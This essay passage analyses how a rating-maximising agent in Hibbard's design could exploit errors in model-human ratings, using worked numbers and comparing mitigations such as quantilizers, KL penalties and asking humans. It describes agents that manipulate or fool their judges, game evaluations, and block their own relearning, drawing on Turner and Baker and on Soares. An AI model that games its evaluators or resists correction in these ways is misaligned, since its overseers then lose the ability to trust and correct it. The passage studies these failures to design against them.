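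Even rare errors can cause trouble. Suppose one future in 10,000 is worthless but looks perfect, so that every model human rates it 1, and no other future is rated as highly. An agent that compares ten futures has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a deceptive one. The chance rises to about 10 percent with 1,000 futures and over 99.9 percent with 100,000. The agent chooses a deceptive future whenever it finds one. Designers who checked 1,000 futures at random would find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten.

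The distribution of the errors matters as much as their average size. When both true values and errors follow a bell curve, a higher rating is always some evidence of a better future. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve, an extremely high rating may be evidence of little except an extreme error. According to titotal, heavy-tailed errors should strengthen the optimiser's curse, while heavy-tailed true values should weaken it because outstanding options then really exist.

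### What the ratings leave out

One systematic source of shared error is anything that people care about but the display doesn't show. Suppose a city has a budget of 100 to divide between what visitors notice, such as parks and buildings, and what they don't, such as honest courts. Each half of life in the city is worth the square root of its share of the budget, so the first improvements count most. Visitors rate only the half they see, while the true value is the average of the two:

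| Spent on what visitors see | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At first, the rating and the true value rise together, so someone who watched the early improvements would conclude that the ratings work. Past the halfway point, the true value falls as the rating rises, and the agent keeps raising the rating until nothing is left for the courts.

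*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes Stuart Russell's general explanation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Soares illustrates this with Hibbard's abandoned 2001 proposal to reward a machine for signs of human happiness. He imagines the possible results varying in how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large they are, and how much their experiences matter morally. In ordinary life, almost everything that looks like a happy human is about two metres tall and matters a great deal. But the highest counts come from tiny objects that need few resources, so the machine would build vast numbers of puppets that imitate happiness. Like Muehlhauser and Helm, Soares doubts that adding prohibitions would help, because each one blocks only one way to raise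 the count and the machine would still look for the highest count it can reach.

Even weak search methods find solutions that their designers overlooked. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce a circuit that generates a regular oscillating signal. Working on physical equipment, the algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. In a simulation containing everything the researchers thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator. Similarly, Liang and colleagues' chatbots, trained on immediate ratings, learned to please customers without helping them.

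### Searching for what the judges will like

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent comes across overrated futures by accident. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that an agent whose goal is a high evaluation has a reason to look for them. They call the part of such a system that proposes plans the actor and the part that scores them the grader. In Hibbard's design, the grader consists of the model humans and the equations that combine their ratings.

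One example is a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could make the child care about working hard, or about plans that she would evaluate as hard work. At first, either version of the child does its homework. As the second version comes to understand her better, it notices that she likes the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher marks to plans that involve him, so it spends more time near him. If it were far more intelligent, it might find a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that makes its model of her return a score of ten million instead of eight or nine. The first version has no reason to look for such a pattern, because scribbling isn't hard work.

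Turner and Baker say explicitly that the grader can be a purely mathematical function, so this argument doesn't involve tampering with a real person or machine. They count an AI that optimises "what humanity would say about each universe-history" as a case of the problem, and Equation 10 is very close to this description.

Taking the judges from the present doesn't fully protect them from manipulation, because a model human sees and hears a future before rating it. A future might contain a speech, a work of art or a religious ceremony that would persuade almost anyone to rate that future 1. The agent can therefore raise a rating by changing the model human's mind.

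Better judges may not solve this. Turner and Baker consider a grader made of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years studying each plan. They expect that some possible plans would impair these people's thinking and make them return an enormous score. They also argue that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one once the planner knows how the judge works and optimises for a high score. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) personally estimates a probability of about 95 percent that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 percent even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

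The argument is strongest against Hibbard's agent as he defines it, because that agent maximises over every available sequence of actions. With two possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences. A practical system would consider far fewer. Turner accepts that the curse is usually mild for someone choosing among a few ordinary plans, such as three research projects, and that a very small set of possible actions would largely avoid the problem. But the safety of a short list of plans depends on the method that produced it. If that method learned to propose whatever gets high ratings, most of the search has already happened before the agent compares the plans.

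Turner proposes building something like the first child, which cares about human welfare directly and uses evaluations to choose among plans without making a high evaluation the goal. This would remove one reason to deceive the judges. However, the machine still has to be given those values, and training might instead produce one that values something similar, such as difficult work for its own sake, which a capable machine would pursue very effectively. Turner thinks that values can be somewhat inaccurate without disaster if the agent isn't searching for flaws in them. That may be right, but nobody has built such a machine. Hibbard's proposal at least states exactly what the agent would maximise.

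### Sampling instead of maximising

If extreme search causes the trouble, designers could have the agent search less. The simplest way is to let it take any action whose rating passes a threshold, which economists call satisficing. Turner and Baker object that most plans that pass a high threshold might still be dangerous. They suspect that on a scale that stops at 1, many bad plans would get the top rating, even if some good ones did too.

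A quantilizer, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed, starts from a collection of actions that people already consider fairly safe, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by rating and picks one at random from the best 10 percent, say, or the best 1 percent. Suppose that ratings in the collection follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and are correct except for one action in 10,000, which leads to a worthless future that everyone rates 1:

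| Agent picks at random from | Chance of the worthless future | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best 10% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Best 1% | 1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Best 0.1% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Best 0.01% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Picking from the top-rated 1 percent of options gets most of the available benefit at a small risk. Picking from a smaller share raises the rating but eventually destroys all the value.

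An agent that picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of the collection is at most $1/q$ times as likely to take any given action as an agent that picks at random from the whole collection. If a random action from the collection does harm $c$ on average, the agent's average harm is at most $c/q$. This bound holds whatever the errors look like and however many people share them, which is an advantage over shrinkage.

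How useful the limit is depends on the collection, though. Turner and Baker ask where the collection would come from and how anyone would choose the fraction. A random selection from all physically possible plans is already unsafe. A collection of ordinary human actions is safer, but it contains few of the discoveries that people might want a very capable machine to make. The risk also builds up over repeated decisions. At 1 percent per decision, an agent that makes 100 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of causing the worthless future at least once.

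### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit the search is to penalise the agent for behaving differently from a policy that people trust, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation. In a common version, the agent maximises its average rating minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the trusted ones. The best solution multiplies each trusted probability by a factor that grows with the rating:

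$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the trusted policy, $r(a)$ is the action's rating, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the agent more freedom.

If ratings consist of a true value and an independent error, both with bell curves, loosening the penalty raises the true value along with the error. Rare, large errors behave very differently. Suppose again that the trusted policy leads to the worthless future once in 10,000 times and that people rate it 1, but that all the other actions have a rating of 0.5:

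| Penalty $\beta$ | Chance of the worthless future |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5% |
| 0.07 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.04 | 96% |

A modest change in the penalty turns a small risk into near certainty. If designers lowered $\beta$ gradually and watched only the average rating, they would see the rating rise towards 1 and might mistake this for success.

Designers who keep an agent close to what people already do also have to decide what "close" means. An autopilot could copy all but one of a trusted pilot's movements during a flight and still crash the plane. Comparing the situations that each policy leads to would be safer, but the agent would have to predict them correctly. Either way, the designers give up the largest improvements, because an agent that stays close to what people do can't do much better than they can.

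### Keeping the objective uncertain

An agent could also allow for errors in its ratings by acting more carefully where they are least reliable. Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum value for the result, then choosing the option that would still reach it with the largest error in its rating. If $r$ is the rating, $r_c$ the minimum and $s$ the typical size of the error, an option's robustness is $(r - r_c)/s$, or zero if $r$ is below $r_c$.

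The familiar future from before has a rating of 0.65 and a typical error of 0.05, and the strange one has a rating of 0.85 and an error of 0.2. If the result must reach 0.4, the familiar future has a robustness of 5 and the strange one 2.25, so the agent chooses the familiar one. If the result must reach 0.7, only the strange future has any robustness. The method doesn't require a full set of probabilities, which Ben-Haim considers the weak point of the Bayesian remedy. But someone must still set the minimum acceptable result, and the agent's choice switches to the strange future once that minimum rises above about 0.58.

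Uncertainty can also give the agent a reason to ask people before it acts, as Russell wants. Suppose a plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth 0.9 and a 0.4 probability of being worth 0.1, while doing nothing is worth 0.5. Going ahead without asking has an expected utility of 0.58. If the agent first asks someone who can tell whether the plan is good, and does nothing if they object, expected utility rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Asking remains worthwhile as long as the person is wrong less than 40 percent of the time about good plans and about bad ones.

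But if the person sees the same misleading display as the model humans and always approves, the agent learns nothing by asking. Any agent that uses disagreement as a warning has a similar problem. When a display fools all the model humans in the same way, they agree, so the agent is least uncertain about the future that most needs checking.

The agent would therefore have to notice what its information doesn't cover, which Soares describes as an open problem. He imagines a machine that has learned from examples of happy and suffering people and needs to know which other features matter. It might spend a week asking its operators about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after the operators have lost interest. The machine may not recognise that the question about brains is the important one, though this would be obvious to people.

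### Learning from its mistakes

Hibbard plans for the agent to relearn human values periodically, which could also correct the ratings of overrated futures once people have lived in them. This works slowly if the agent learns about only one future from each disappointment. In the example with 1,000 futures worth 0.5, about 23 have ratings above 0.7. An agent that started in the familiar future worth 0.7 would try all 23 before returning to it. If the agent could learn why people were disappointed by the first few, it might avoid most of the others. Either way, it must be able to go back and people must survive to correct the rating, so relearning can't fix an error that leads to extinction.

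Hibbard himself warned that the agent may also have a reason to prevent the relearning. Soares doubts that restrictions can reliably protect the learning code once a machine understands itself well enough to get round them. He would prefer an agent that rates removing its own ability to learn as a poor option, even when it could do so, but in 2015 he knew of no complete design for one.

In his book, Hibbard addresses this problem by proposing agents that model themselves, so that they can avoid conflicts between their current utility function and the definition that updates it. Because it is hard to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, he also proposes estimating the probability that a design will fail and minimising it. This is sensible, but the optimizer's curse applies too. If designers compare many designs and build the one with the lowest estimated chance of failure, its true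 chance of failure is probably higher than they think.
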